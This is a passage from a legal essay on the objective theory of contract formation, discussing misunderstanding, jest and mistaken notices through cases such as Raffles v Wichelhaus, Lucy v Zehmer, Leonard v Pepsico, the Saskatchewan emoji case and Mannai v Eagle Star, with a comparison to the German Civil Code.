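The *Restatement (Second)* generalises this idea in two sections. Section 20 concerns whether a misunderstanding prevents a contract from forming, and section 201 concerns whose meaning governs. Together they give a court the following procedure:

1. If both parties attached the same meaning to a term, that meaning governs.
2. If they attached materially different meanings, the court asks what each knew when they made the agreement. One party's meaning governs if he did not know of any different meaning and the other party knew his. It also governs if he had no reason to know of a different meaning and the other party had reason to know his.
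3. In every other case neither party has to accept the other's meaning, "even though the result may be a failure of mutual assent".

A person has reason to know whatever a reasonable person with the same information would infer, and does not have to look for more information.

The table applies the procedure to invented versions of the cotton sale. In every row except the first, the buyers mean the October ship and the seller means the December ship.

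| Did the seller know the buyers' meaning? | Did the buyers know the seller's meaning? | Invented facts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both meant the October ship | Both meant the October ship | Prices change, and the seller offers December cotton because the contract says only "Peerless" | Contract for October cotton |
| No reason to know | No reason to know | Each side has heard of only one *Peerless* | No contract |
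| Knew | No reason to know | A broker tells the seller that the buyers are counting on the October ship | Contract for October cotton |
| Had reason to know | No reason to know | The buyers write that they need the cotton in February, and the seller overlooks that his ship cannot arrive by then | Contract for October cotton |
| Knew | Had reason to know | The broker tells the seller, and the buyers overlook a mention of December in the seller's letter | Contract for October cotton |
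| No reason to know | Knew or had reason to know | The seller's letter mentions December, and the buyers either notice and keep quiet or fail to notice | Contract for December cotton |
| Had reason to know | Knew | The buyers notice the mention of December, and the seller overlooks their request for February delivery | Contract for December cotton |
| Had reason to know | Had reason to know | Each side's letter contains a clue, and neither side notices the other's | No contract |
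| Knew | Knew | The broker tells each side what the other means, and both keep quiet | No contract |

The first result shows that a meaning shared by both parties can resolve an ambiguity in the words. It can even override a word's ordinary meaning, as a German court held in a case where the buyer and seller both meant whale meat but used the Norwegian word for shark meat.

If the seller knew the buyers' meaning and the buyers merely had reason to know the seller's, the better reading of section 20 is that the buyers' meaning prevails. Under section 20, there is also no assent when "each party has reason to know" the other's meaning. A seller who knows a fact presumably has reason to know it, so that clause might seem to leave no contract. But then the separate rule about actual knowledge would never change a result. The buyers could have avoided the confusion by reading more carefully, but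 the seller saw it happening and took advantage of it.

In a harder variation, the seller has seen both ships on a list of sailings but does not know which one the buyers mean. He knows the name is ambiguous and could easily have asked. Yet under the wording of the rule, the buyers' meaning governs only if he had reason to know what they meant, and he could not learn that from the list. He would have reason to know if he had also learned that the buyers had heard only of the October ship. Without such a clue there is probably no contract, even though he was better placed than the buyers to prevent the misunderstanding.

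The word "materially" deals with part of Milward's argument. If the two ships had been due on the same day with identical cotton, the buyers' mistake about which ship was meant would hardly have mattered, and a court could reasonably have held them to the sale. But the ships sailed two months apart while prices were moving, so the difference was material.

It is impossible to say for certain where the real case belongs in the table, because the buyers pleaded what they had meant but not what they knew about Raffles's meaning or what he knew about theirs. A court applying the *Restatement* would need those facts, and it would need the same kind of facts in the chicken case. There, Stovicek's answer and the price arguably gave the buyer reason to know that the seller meant chicken of any kind. If the seller had no comparable reason to know that the buyer meant broilers, the seller's meaning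 would govern, and Friendly's first ground would be sounder than his second.

### New oats and old oats

A buyer can be badly mistaken without misunderstanding what the seller has promised. That distinction separated the issues in *Smith v. Hughes* (1871), the Queen's Bench case in which Blackburn stated his objective test. Smith, a farmer, showed a sample of oats to the manager of Hughes, a racehorse trainer. The manager kept the sample for a day and then ordered the whole quantity. Hughes wanted old oats and refused these when they turned out to be new. The two sides disagreed about whether anyone had used the word "old".

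The trial judge told the jury to find for Hughes if the word "old" had been used, or if Smith thought Hughes believed he was contracting for old oats. The jury found for Hughes, but the higher court ordered a new trial because the second instruction did not distinguish between two different mistakes.

If Hughes thought simply that the oats were old, he was mistaken about the oats and would have to pay for them, even if Smith noticed the mistake and said nothing. In the words of the official headnote, "passive acquiescence" by a seller in the buyer's self-deception does not let the buyer avoid the contract. If Hughes thought that Smith was *promising* him old oats, he was mistaken about the terms, and Smith could not make him buy new ones if Smith knew that Hughes had accepted on that understanding.

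The same distinction applies to cotton. Suppose both sides mean the December ship, but the buyers wrongly believe that the bales aboard are of a finer grade than the contract guarantees, and the seller knows this. The buyers have understood the promise, so they must pay. If they instead believe that the seller is guaranteeing the finer grade, and he knows that, he can't hold them to the lower one.

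One reason for drawing the line here is that traders profit from knowing more than others about goods and prices, and a duty to correct every error would remove much of the reward for finding things out. A seller gains no such reward from knowing that the buyer has misread his promise. But the line is hard for a jury to apply. A trainer looking at a handful of oats may think only "these are old", without considering whether their age is a fact about the oats or part of the bargain. The decision has also troubled judges. The legal database vLex's *Smith v Hughes* page quotes *Great Peace Shipping* (2002), where the English Court of Appeal called the decision "that difficult case" and said that it had nothing to do with common mistake, an error that both parties share.

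### Thirty thousand hare skins

In *Hartog v Colin and Shields* (1939), the mistake was plainly about a term. The sellers offered Hartog 30,000 Argentine hare skins and meant to price them per piece, but quoted the price per pound. About three skins went to the pound, so he would have paid roughly a third of what the sellers intended. He accepted, and sued when the sellers did not deliver.

The words of the offer were clear, since "per pound" cannot mean "per piece". If Hartog had known nothing about the trade, he might have been entitled to take the offer at face value. But the earlier discussions had priced the skins by the piece, as was usual in the trade. The court held that he could not reasonably have supposed that the offer expressed the sellers' real intention, and that he must have known it was a mistake, so his acceptance did not create a binding contract. Lawyers call what he tried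 to do "snapping up" an offer. vLex's *Hartog v Colin & Shields* page quotes the later case of *Shogun Finance Ltd v Hudson* for the general rule that someone who knows an offeror does not intend the natural meaning of his words cannot bind him by purporting to accept.

An American court applying section 201 might go further. If Hartog knew that the sellers meant a price per piece, and they did not know that he was relying on the price per pound, their meaning would govern and he would have bought the skins at the higher price. The English court did not need to decide this, since the sellers were only defending against his claim. The question would have mattered if the market had collapsed and the sellers had wanted to hold him to the sale. The *Restatement* result seems fair in that situation, because Hartog knew what they meant to offer when he accepted.

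English courts have treated a party who helped cause the other side's mistake much like one who knew of it. *The Objective Theory of Contract and the Rule in L'Estrange v. Graucob* (Samek, 1974) discusses a summary of the cases by another legal scholar, J. R. Spencer. It includes *Scriven v. Hindley* (1913), where a man at an auction bid for tow, the coarse fibre left over from processing, believing it was hemp, partly because the lots were confusingly arranged. Spencer concluded that a person who leads the other side to believe he consents is bound, unless the other side knew that he did not really consent or had helped to mislead him.

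### An objective rule about states of mind

Section 20 of the *Restatement* describes this in objective terms, saying that when a misunderstanding prevents a contract, there is "no manifestation of mutual assent". Yet in *Raffles* the manifestations matched, since both sides agreed to the same words about the same number of bales. Only someone who knows what each party privately meant, and what each knew about the other, can conclude that mutual assent was missing.

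Blackburn's test has the same feature. He began from the position that there is no contract if the parties are not *ad idem*, unless the circumstances prevent one of them from denying that he agreed to the other's terms. His proviso that the other party must have contracted "upon that belief" concerns that party's actual state of mind. Hartog failed to meet it because he did not believe that the sellers meant what they wrote.

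Under a fully objective test, a contract would mean what a reasonable eavesdropper would have understood, regardless of what either party understood. Spencer called this the "fly on the wall" theory and found it unworkable. He pointed out that to decide *Raffles*, the fly would need to know every ship sailing from Bombay to Liverpool. He also imagined two immigrants with little English who agree on the sale of a "bull", both thinking the word means a cow. On the fly's understanding, the contract is for a bull, which neither wants.

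Samek replied that no serious writer held so crude a theory. He also didn't think the result about the bull was absurd, as long as the courts could then grant relief on grounds of fairness. That would protect the immigrants, but to know that they needed relief, a court would have to find out what they had both meant, which it had refused to consider when interpreting the contract.

In *Contract as Agreement*, Solan attributes the appeal of the objective theory to a narrow choice of examples, in which a speaker is bound because a reasonable person would hear a promise, whether or not he intended one. These examples make the speaker's intention look irrelevant, but they omit what the hearer understood. Courts will not enforce a statement that neither side took as a promise, even if a reasonable person would have, and they will enforce one that both sides took as a promise, even if a reasonable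 person would not have. Solan concludes that contract law rests on actual agreement, and that the objective rule handles one group of cases within it.

He is right about the cases where the parties shared a meaning. His account fits less well where one side merely had reason to know what the other meant. A seller who overlooked the buyers' request for February delivery meant December cotton, so there was no actual agreement on October cotton for the court to enforce. The seller is bound because he had the better chance to notice the confusion. Here the rule assigns responsibility for a failure to agree, and the parties' actual thoughts matter because responsibility depends partly on what they knew.

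### Convenient misunderstandings

Milward told the judges that his opponent "only says that he fancied the ship was a different one". Anyone can say that, and a buyer in a falling market has a reason to. If courts accepted such claims too readily, contracts would give little protection when prices changed. Solan and colleagues similarly worry that parties, coached by their lawyers, would need only to say that they disagree about a word.

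A party claiming a misunderstanding must point to a second meaning that the words could reasonably bear in the circumstances, because courts do not treat disagreement alone as proof of ambiguity. The buyers in *Raffles* had more than their own testimony, since there were two ships called *Peerless*. In *Rossetto v. Pabst Brewing Co.* (2000), a United States appeals court described the existence of the second ship as objective evidence of ambiguity. If only one *Peerless* had sailed, the buyers could not have escaped the contract by saying that they were thinking of another ship.

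The buyers would also have to have meant the October ship when they made the contract, and at a trial their later conduct would be evidence of whether they did. A firm that expects cotton from the first *Peerless* will presumably ask for it when the ship docks. If the buyers said nothing while it unloaded and raised the misunderstanding only after the price fell, a jury would have good reason to disbelieve them. Raffles chose to demur, so nobody tested their story in this way, which partly explains why they won so easily.

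Even an honest misunderstanding may not prevent a contract. The Estates Gazette, a property journal, reported a dispute over a 1979 agreement for the use of farmland. The owner meant to grant only limited grazing rights, while the people taking the land expected to farm it all year. The trial judge found that one of the people taking the land had appeared to ask only for grazing, and that the owner had understood the request that way. He nevertheless held that there was no agreement because the two sides had different things in mind. The Court of Appeal applied Blackburn's test and reversed him. It held that there was an agreement for limited grazing because the request had reasonably conveyed that to the owner, even though the other side had planned to do more.

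These safeguards are weakest when a judge has to decide from the text alone whether a second meaning is reasonable, since judges tend to overestimate how many people share their own reading. The safeguards also cannot remove luck from the outcome. Solan and colleagues note that a finding of no contract always favours the party who would otherwise have to perform. They think it a poor answer to insurance disputes, where it would leave the policyholder with no cover. In a sale, the party who gains depends on the market. The misunderstanding helped the buyers because cotton prices fell, but if prices had risen, Raffles would have had a reason to insist that he had meant a different ship.

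## The farm sale and the fighter jet: jokes, bluffs and casual signs of agreement

Raffles and his buyers both meant to make a contract, and disagreed only about which ship it concerned. Other defendants claim they never meant to make a contract, because they were joking, bluffing or trying to end a conversation. The best-known American case of this kind began in a Virginia restaurant on the Saturday before Christmas 1952.

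A. H. Zehmer ran the restaurant and owned the Ferguson farm, 471.6 acres that W. O. Lucy, a lumberman and farmer, had long wanted to buy. Lucy left that night with a restaurant bill. On the back, Zehmer and his wife had signed an agreement to sell him the farm "complete" for $50,000 if the title satisfied Lucy. Zehmer later refused to sell, and Lucy sued. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, Buchanan (1954) gave the opinion of Virginia's highest court and set out each man's account of what happened.

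Lucy testified that he bet Zehmer would not take $50,000 for the farm. Zehmer said he would, but doubted that Lucy would pay it. At Lucy's request, Zehmer wrote an agreement to sell on the bill, using the word "I". Lucy told him to change this to "We" because Mrs Zehmer would have to sign too, so Zehmer tore up the first version and wrote another. Lucy asked for the clause about title, and Zehmer suggested the word "complete". The discussion lasted thirty or forty minutes. When Lucy offered $5 to bind the bargain, Zehmer said this was unnecessary because Lucy already had a signed agreement.

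Zehmer testified that he had been drinking all afternoon and was "high as a Georgia pine". The two men had argued about whether Lucy could produce $50,000 in cash, and Zehmer wrote the note to make Lucy admit that he could not. Zehmer's wife refused to sign until he whispered that he was only needling Lucy. Then Lucy pocketed the paper and put down $5, and Zehmer told him that this was "beer and liquor talking" and that the farm was not for sale. When Zehmer examined the note on the stand, he was astonished to find that he had misspelled "Ferguson" and "satisfactory".

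The trial court dismissed Lucy's suit. The higher court reversed and ordered specific performance, requiring the Zehmers to go through with the sale of the farm. Zehmer's drinking did not help his case because his own lawyer conceded that he had been sober enough to make a contract.

The court gave two grounds. It first found that the sale was serious, citing the long discussion, the second draft, the clause about title and the fact that neither of the Zehmers asked for the paper back. It then held that Zehmer had made a contract even if he had been joking, because nothing he said or did before the signing had shown Lucy that he was, and he had whispered to his wife so that Lucy would not hear.

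### What Lucy believed

The court found that Lucy actually believed the sale was serious and was warranted in believing it. The case therefore supports a two-part test: a reasonable person in the hearer's position would have taken the speaker to be serious, and the hearer himself did. The opinion also states that "mental assent of the parties is not requisite for the formation of a contract", which, taken alone, would make Lucy's state of mind as irrelevant as Zehmer's. In *Agentic...Zombies?*, a post about agreements between software agents, the contracts teacher Hoffman insists that the two-part test is the law and that Holmes's version, which looks only at outward signs, is not.

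The second part limits the objective test. Without it, Lucy could have seen through the bluff, kept quiet and claimed the farm because an outsider would have been fooled. In *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, Hoffman explains that contract law is meant to keep people from suing on contracts they privately discounted when they made them. The English court refused to let Hartog profit from the mispriced hare skins for much the same reason.

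Hoffman teaches *Lucy* as open to criticism on this very point. He cites three signs that Lucy may not have believed he had a real deal:

- Lucy brought liquor and a witness with him.
- He hurried to formalise the purchase the next day.
- He offered $5 to seal a bargain that, if real, was already complete.

Hoffman admits that all three arguments are "flippable", and Lucy's testimony suggests how to flip them. Lucy said that seven or eight years earlier Zehmer had accepted an offer of $20,000 for the farm, then backed out because the agreement was only verbal. A buyer with that experience might well want a witness, a signature and a deposit because he doubted that Zehmer would keep his word, even if he thought Zehmer had really agreed to sell. On Sunday Lucy arranged for his brother to take a half share, and on Monday he engaged an attorney to examine the title. A buyer who believed the sale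 was real would do these things, but so would one who suspected a bluff and wanted evidence against Zehmer.

The court did not have to decide whether a hearer who is unsure if the speaker is serious can enforce the promise. If the hearer must believe that the speaker is serious, one who thinks the chances are even has no contract. But the opinion also quotes a narrower rule from the first *Restatement*, under which the speaker's hidden meaning counts only if the other party knows of it. Under that rule, a hearer who merely suspects a joke could enforce the promise. The choice between these rules matters most when people have been drinking and daring each other, because they may not have settled views about how serious anyone is.

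Hoffman describes Solan's explanation for why stories like Zehmer's fail, which is that courts do not trust what a party says about his own thoughts once he wants to escape a deal. This fits the court's first ground, but on the second ground the court assumed that the story was true and still ruled for Lucy. That ground needs a reason for protecting Lucy even if Zehmer really was joking.

### Seven million Pepsi Points

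In the mid-1990s PepsiCo gave customers points for buying its drinks, and they could exchange the points for goods in a catalogue. A television advertisement showed a teenager with a T-shirt, sunglasses and a leather jacket, and displayed the number of points needed for each. He then landed a Harrier, a military jet that can land vertically, at his school, and a caption read "7,000,000 PEPSI POINTS".

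Customers could also buy points for ten cents each, so the jet would cost $700,000. John Leonard raised the money from acquaintances, as The Seattle Times' *Judge* (1999) reported. He sent in 15 points and a cheque for $700,008.50 to cover the other 6,999,985 points and a $10 shipping charge. PepsiCo replied that the jet was "fanciful", apologised for any confusion and enclosed coupons for free drinks.

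Leonard asked for specific performance, as Lucy had. In *Leonard v. Pepsico, Inc*, Wood (1999), a judge of the federal trial court in Manhattan, ruled for PepsiCo without a trial. She held that "no objective person could reasonably have concluded" that the company was offering a jet (quoted in Netflix Tudum's *Pepsi Court Case Explainer*).

Several features of the advertisement made it clear that it was joking about the jet. In Wood's description, which WordDisk's *Leonard v. Pepsico, Inc* reproduces, the jet lands next to a bicycle rack and its wind strips a teacher down to his underwear. The idea of commuting to school in an attack aircraft is absurd. The price was also implausibly low, since a Harrier cost about $23 million and Leonard was claiming one for 3 per cent of that. LexPlug's *Leonard v. Pepsico* notes that the catalogue mentioned in the advertisement did not list a jet.

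Zehmer's conduct had none of these features. He discussed terms with one buyer for more than half an hour and signed a document naming that buyer. The price was more than four times the $11,000 he had paid for the farm, so a buyer had no reason to think it too good to be true. Unlike PepsiCo, whose joke depended on viewers recognising it, Zehmer needed Lucy to take him seriously, at least for a moment, for his bluff to work.

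Leonard went to a good deal of trouble over the jet and may have been sincere, but sincerity satisfies only the second part of the test. He argued that a jury should decide the first part, and that its members should come from the "Pepsi Generation" at which the company had aimed its advertising. Wood rejected this. The argument was weak on these facts, because a viewer of any age could compare $700,000 with the cost of a fighter jet. It had some force in general, though, because people of different ages find different things funny, and a judge who decides what any reasonable person would think may be describing her own reaction.

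Besides the joke, the judge relied on the rule that an advertisement is ordinarily an invitation to customers to make offers, and on the lack of the signed document that the law requires for large sales. PepsiCo later showed the advertisement again with the price raised to 700 million points. At ten cents a point, that is $70 million, about three times what the aircraft cost.

### A brush-off and a thumbs-up

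A speaker can also convey agreement carelessly, without joking or bluffing. In the Missouri case, Embry's contract had already run out when the company president told him "Go ahead, you're all right". By the president's account, he was busy and put the question off. The company dismissed Embry about two months later, and he sued for the rest of the year's pay.

The trial judge told the jury that there was no contract unless both men had intended to make one, and the jury found for the company. The appeal court reversed the judgment because of that instruction, and in effect applied the two-part test almost half a century before *Lucy*. By his own account, Embry had asked a question that needed an immediate answer, because he would otherwise have looked for another job. A president who only wanted to get back to work could have said that he had not decided. But if Embry had noticed that the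 president was just putting him off, he would have had no contract, however reassuring the words sounded.

A more recent dispute, from the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, depended on the meaning of an emoji. Chris Achter ran a farming company that regularly sold grain to South West Terminal. On 26 March 2021 the terminal's buyer, Kent Mickleborough, texted farmers to say he would pay $17 a bushel for flax delivered in the autumn. After speaking to Achter by phone, Mickleborough drew up a contract for 87 tonnes, signed it, photographed the front page and texted the picture with the words "Please confirm flax contract". Achter replied with a thumbs-up emoji.

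The flax crop failed, and Achter's company delivered nothing. By the end of November the price had risen to $41 a bushel. The terminal claimed the difference, $82,200.21. Achter said his thumbs-up meant only that he had received the picture. He said he had expected the full contract to follow, with a clause excusing him if the crop failed.

Keene (2023), in *South West Terminal Ltd. v Achter Land & Cattle Ltd*, asked what an informed, objective bystander would have understood. He started with a dictionary definition of the emoji, which included "assent", but relied mainly on how the two men had done business before. Three times in 2020, Mickleborough had texted Achter a photo of a contract for durum wheat and asked him to confirm it. Achter had answered "Looks good", "Ok" and "Yup", and each time he had delivered the wheat and been paid. Someone who knew this would read the thumbs-up as another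 "Yup". Achter admitted that he had never mentioned a crop-failure clause to Mickleborough, so his expectation of one was irrelevant.

Keene did not believe Achter's account. He found that Achter had in fact approved the contract, and Mickleborough swore that he had understood the emoji that way at the time. On those findings the terminal would have won under a subjective theory too, so the decision does not show that the objective test overrides a sincere misunderstanding.

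On appeal, all three judges agreed that there was a contract. In *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v South West Terminal Ltd*, Leurer and Barrington-Foote (2024) disagreed about a provincial statute that bars a lawsuit on a sale of goods worth $50 or more unless the party being sued has signed a note of the sale or an exception applies. Leurer, for the majority, held that the thumbs-up was a signature because it showed that Achter agreed and came from a telephone that identified him. He added that it would have been a mistake to hold that the emoji always means "I agree". He compared it to an "X", which can be a signature, a sign of disagreement or a mark made to test a pen.

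Barrington-Foote dissented on the signature, objecting that under the majority's reasoning any text message that says yes would count as signed, and the statutory requirement would have no effect. One purpose of a signature is to make people notice that they are binding themselves. Achter had earlier told Mickleborough that he couldn't work out how to sign on his new phone, which suggests that he did not think of a quick reply as signing. The majority's decision stands because the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal in *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v. South West Terminal Ltd* (2025).

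The dissent suggests a way to deal with casual assent without changing the objective test. A legislature can require a formal step for certain contracts, so that a hearer who wants an enforceable promise has to ask for more than a nod. The drawback is that some people will escape agreements they really made, and Barrington-Foote would have let Achter's company do so.

### Jests in the German Civil Code

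American law either enforces the whole bargain for a hearer in Lucy's position or gives that hearer nothing. The German Civil Code, the *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, distinguishes between two kinds of insincere speaker and allows an intermediate result for one of them.

Under section 116, a declaration is valid even if the speaker secretly intends not to be bound, unless the person he makes it to knows of that intention. Under section 118, which LawEuro's *Title 1. Capacity to contract* gives in English, a declaration is void if the speaker does not mean it and expects the other person to realise this, even if that person reasonably took it seriously.

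Section 122 then requires the speaker to compensate the other person for what he lost by relying on the declaration, up to the value that a valid contract would have had for him. The other person gets nothing if he knew or should have known that the speaker was not serious.

| What the speaker expected | What the hearer understood | Under the test in *Lucy* | Under the German code |
|---|---|---|---|
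| The hearer would take him seriously | Reasonably took him seriously | Contract | Contract (section 116) |
| The hearer would take him seriously | Knew he did not mean it | No contract | No contract (section 116) |
| The hearer would see the joke | Reasonably took him seriously | Contract | No contract, but compensation for reliance (sections 118 and 122) |
| The hearer would see the joke | Should have seen it but did not | No contract | No contract and no compensation (sections 118 and 122) |

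Leonard belongs in the last row. Zehmer is harder to place. If he was bluffing and hid this from Lucy, as the whispering suggests, section 116 would hold him to his word just as the Virginia court did. But he also testified that he had turned down about twenty-five offers for the farm, several of them from Lucy. He might have argued that he expected an old acquaintance to recognise the note as more of the same banter, and in that case section 118 would apply. (A German court would never have reached the point, because a contract to sell land there requires a notary.)

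Suppose the farm was worth $60,000 and Lucy had spent $200 to have the title examined. Enforcing the contract would give him a farm worth $10,000 more than he pays. Under section 122, he would recover $200. If he had instead spent $12,000 preparing to take over the farm, he could recover at most $10,000, because the joke should not leave him better off than a real sale would have.

The German approach makes the outcome depend on what the speaker privately expected, and a seller who regrets a sale has every reason to say that he expected a laugh. Compensation for reliance can also be too small. Someone in Embry's position who stayed in his job because of a reassuring answer would have to prove what other work he had missed, whereas a year's salary is easy to calculate. (Reliance is one of several reasons for holding people to appearances, and the case of the garbled telegram raises the others.)

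Still, the code allows a court to protect the hearer without enforcing the bargain, which suits a joke that comes to light quickly. On Zehmer's account, he told Lucy within minutes that he was not selling, before Lucy had spent anything. Lucy said that he first heard this on the Tuesday, a day after he had engaged the attorney. If Zehmer had honestly expected Lucy to see the joke, he would keep the farm on either account. Section 122 would then give Lucy nothing on Zehmer's account, and the attorney's charges up to that Tuesday on Lucy's.

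## The notice with the wrong date: who the reasonable recipient is and what that person knows

Someone who knows the history between two grain traders may understand a thumbs-up as "yes", while someone who doesn't can infer much less from it. An objective test must therefore specify what its imagined reader knows. In 1997 the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, had to decide this because a tenant's notice gave a date that was wrong by one day.

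Mannai Investment leased premises in Jermyn Street, London, from Eagle Star Life Assurance under two ten-year leases that ran from and including 13 January 1992. Clause 7(13) let the tenant end each lease on the third anniversary of that date by giving at least six months' written notice. Rents in the area fell, and Mannai decided to leave. In June 1994 it gave notices "Pursuant to Clause 7(13)" that it was ending the leases on 12 January 1995, one day before the anniversary. Eagle Star replied that the notices had no effect. If Eagle Star was right, Mannai would have to pay rent for another seven years, because the clause gave it only one chance to leave.

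The trial judge held the notices valid, reasoning that the last moment of 12 January is also the first moment of 13 January. No higher court accepted this. The Court of Appeal followed its own decision in *Hankey v Clavering* (1942) and ruled for Eagle Star. In *Hankey*, a landlord's notice named 21 December when the lease required 25 December. Lord Greene called the date "obviously a slip" but held the notice invalid, however certain the recipient might be of the mistake. The House of Lords disapproved *Hankey* and ruled for Mannai by three to two. Estates Gazette's *Mannai Investment Co Ltd v Eagle Star Life Assurance Co Ltd* contains the reasons of all five judges.

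### The majority's reader

Lord Steyn asked how a reasonable recipient would have understood the notices, so what Eagle Star itself had thought was irrelevant. He assumed that this recipient would know clause 7(13) and the correct anniversary, because a landlord who receives a notice under a lease would have the lease in mind. Such a reader would see that Mannai wanted to use its right to leave and had misstated the date. Steyn adopted a test from *Carradine Properties v Aslam* (1976). The test was whether the notice is "quite clear to a reasonable tenant reading it" and whether it could mislead him.

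Eagle Star objected that Mannai might have misread the clause and meant to write 12 January, rather than making a slip of the pen. That was probably true, and even Lord Goff, who dissented, accepted that Mannai had taken the clause to refer to the end of the third year, which fell on the 12th. Lord Steyn dismissed the objection as speculation about subjective intention, but Lord Hoffmann had a better answer. Mannai intended to leave on 12 January and also to leave on the date the lease allowed, and it wrongly believed that these were the same day. A sensible recipient would see that the second intention mattered more, because it was too improbable that Mannai wanted to leave only if it could do so on the 12th.

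Hoffmann built his argument on everyday conversation. When Mrs Malaprop calls someone "as obstinate as an allegory on the banks of the Nile", her hearers know enough about the Nile to realise she means "alligator". If an acquaintance asks after "Mary", a man whose wife is called Jane may understand that his wife is meant and answer that she is very well. Hoffmann concluded that the meaning of words differs from "what would be understood as the meaning of a person who uses words". To work out what a person means, a hearer uses the background as well as dictionaries and grammar. A person who writes "12 January" can therefore make it plain that he means the 13th, even though the words never mean that. Hoffmann was describing Grice's speaker meaning as a reasonable hearer would reconstruct it.

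He then traced the earlier judges' result, which common sense could not produce, to an old rule of evidence. If the words of a document fitted some person or thing exactly, the court could not hear evidence that the writer meant another. In 1802 a landlord told his tenant to leave the Waterman's Arms in Limehouse. Limehouse had no Waterman's Arms, so the rule did not apply, and the notice validly ended a tenancy of the Bricklayer's Arms. But in 1870 a judge held that a will had appointed a boy of 12 as executor, although the testator had almost certainly meant the boy's father, an old friend with a very similar name.

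Hoffmann showed how odd the rule was by imagining a man who has bought tickets for a Beethoven concert on 13 January and tells his friend, "I'll see you at the Festival Hall concert on January 12." Under the old rule, he would be taken to mean the concert on the 13th if the hall is empty on the 12th, but the Stockhausen concert if another orchestra is playing one there that night. Since 12 January 1995 was a real date, the rule likewise stopped the court from using the lease to correct the date in the notice.

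Hoffmann thought the rule rested on an "ancient fallacy" that names and descriptions refer to things by themselves, when in fact people use words to refer to things. Holmes's treatment of "Peerless" as two names depended on much the same assumption.

### The key and the lock

Goff did not deny that Eagle Star had understood the message. He objected that the parties had agreed on the kind of notice that would end the lease and Mannai had not given it. He wrote that "the key does not fit the lock", and that it made no difference that the landlord could see what the tenant was trying to do.

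Hoffmann accepted that a tenant must comply strictly with such a clause. If the lease had required blue paper, a clear notice on pink paper would have failed. But he thought clause 7(13) required the tenant only to convey a certain meaning, which the tenant had done. So the two judges disagreed mainly about what the clause required. Goff thought it required a notice expressed to take effect on the right date, because courts had read such clauses that way for well over a century and people had drafted countless leases on that understanding. He added that tenants could easily avoid the problem by including a fallback phrase that identified the date by reference to the lease.

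The appeal to settled practice is weaker than it sounds. Landlords may rely on the rule that a tenant must give six months' notice, but they do not plan on the tenant getting the date wrong by a day. Hoffmann called the landlord's gain from such a mistake "an adventitious bonus".

Lord Jauncey, the other dissenter, raised the harder objection that everyone who serves a notice under a lease presumably wants it to be valid, so a court could use that intention to correct an error of any size. He would have corrected only mistakes visible in the notice itself, such as the one in *Carradine*, where a landlord writing in 1974 had purported to end a lease in 1973. The majority answered that the notice must leave a reasonable recipient in no doubt. That test easily covers an error of one day. But if Mannai had named 12 March, a landlord might have wondered whether it was claiming a right to stay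 two months longer, and judges could well disagree about whether that doubt was reasonable.

The lease was the only background the majority needed, and it helped them that both sides had it. Hoffmann accepted that some documents should be read with less background knowledge. For example, a bank that pays a seller under a commercial credit has to judge the seller's papers "upon their face", because otherwise the same papers might mean different things to people who knew different facts.

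### Five principles from a badly drafted form

A month later Hoffmann extended this reasoning to contracts in general in the House of Lords' *Investors Compensation Scheme v. West Bromwich Building Society* (1997, usually cited by the 1998 date of its law report). Financial advisers had persuaded homeowners, many of them elderly, to mortgage their houses and invest the money, and the homeowners had lost heavily. A company set up to compensate investors paid them and took over their claims. Its claim form excluded from this transfer "Any claim (whether sounding in rescission for undue influence or otherwise)" by which an investor sought to reduce his debt to the building society that had lent him the money. Rescission means undoing a contract, here the mortgage.

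Grammatically, the clause let the investors keep every claim that would reduce the debt, including claims for damages. The company argued that they had kept only claims for rescission. To agree, a court in effect had to move the opening bracket so that the phrase read "any claim sounding in rescission (whether for undue influence or otherwise)". Hoffmann, for the majority, was willing to do so. He compared the original wording to a lease that forbids "any pets (whether neutered Persian cats or otherwise)". He also thought it very odd that the company would take over the claims for damages against the investors' solicitors but leave the investors with a claim for the same damages against the lender.

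He stated five principles:

1. Interpretation seeks the meaning that the document would convey to a reasonable person who had all the background knowledge reasonably available to the parties when they made the contract.
2. That background includes "absolutely anything" that would have affected how a reasonable person understood the language.
3. Courts nevertheless exclude the parties' earlier negotiations and their statements about their own intentions, for practical reasons.
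4. The meaning of a document is what the parties would reasonably be understood to mean by it, which may differ from the meaning of its words. The background can show that they used the wrong words or syntax.
5. Courts usually give words their ordinary meaning because people seldom make linguistic mistakes in formal documents. But if something has clearly gone wrong with the language, judges need not attribute to the parties an intention that they plainly could not have had.

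The phrase "absolutely anything" encouraged lawyers to bring in a lot of material. In *BCCI v Ali* (2001), Hoffmann explained that he had meant anything a reasonable person would have regarded as relevant. This limit is modest, since the judge has to decide what that person would think relevant.

Lord Lloyd also applied an objective test to the clause, but he imagined a different reader and dissented. He put himself in the position of an ordinary investor who received the form, with a lawyer "at his elbow" to explain the word "abatement". That investor would have passed quickly over the brackets and understood that he could still sue the lender to reduce his debt. Lord Hoffmann assumed that lawyers would read the form, while investors would read the accompanying explanatory note, which told them they were giving up all their rights against anyone else.

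### Choosing the reader

The *Mannai* majority put the reader in the landlord's place, which made sense because a notice has one author and one addressee. Both parties to a contract use its words, so courts give the reader the knowledge the parties shared and exclude facts that only one of them could have known, such as the fact about Anna's kitchen. The reader in *Hankey* was closer to a detached observer. Hoffmann pointed out that the old cases made sense only on the "artificial assumption" that the reader did not know the correct date.

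Courts have been less consistent about which facts the reader knows. Hoffmann's first principle covers facts "reasonably" available to the parties. The Supreme Court has also referred to facts "known or assumed by the parties", in a passage that The In-House Lawyer quotes. These formulas differ when one side could have discovered a fact but did not. Trade knowledge raises a similar problem when one party is new to the trade, as the seller was in the chicken case.

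Suppose that Laura, who organises concerts, emails a hire firm in Bristol in March: "Please put up the marquee in the park on 4/5."

A reader who knows only that an English firm received this message takes it to mean 4 May, because British writers put the day first. A second reader knows everything that Laura and the firm both know, including that Laura works in Chicago and put the month first in three earlier orders. This reader takes her to mean 5 April. A third reader has also seen the park's public booking page, which the firm never opened. It shows that Laura's company has hired the park only for 4 May. This reader takes the date to be 4 May and supposes that Laura switched to the British order for a British supplier.

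If the court assumes the reasonable recipient has only the knowledge the parties shared, a crew that arrives on 5 April is on time. If it adds whatever information was reasonably available, the firm may have broken its contract, depending on whether a careful hire firm would check a booking page before sending out a crew. That would require more of the firm than the American "reason to know" standard does. It also seems hard on the firm, because Laura knew about the booking and could have mentioned it.

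The third reader also assumed that Laura would not want a marquee in a park she had not hired. Most people would assume this without noticing. Assumptions of this kind become controversial when the words are clear and the only sign of a mistake is that one side has made a terrible bargain.

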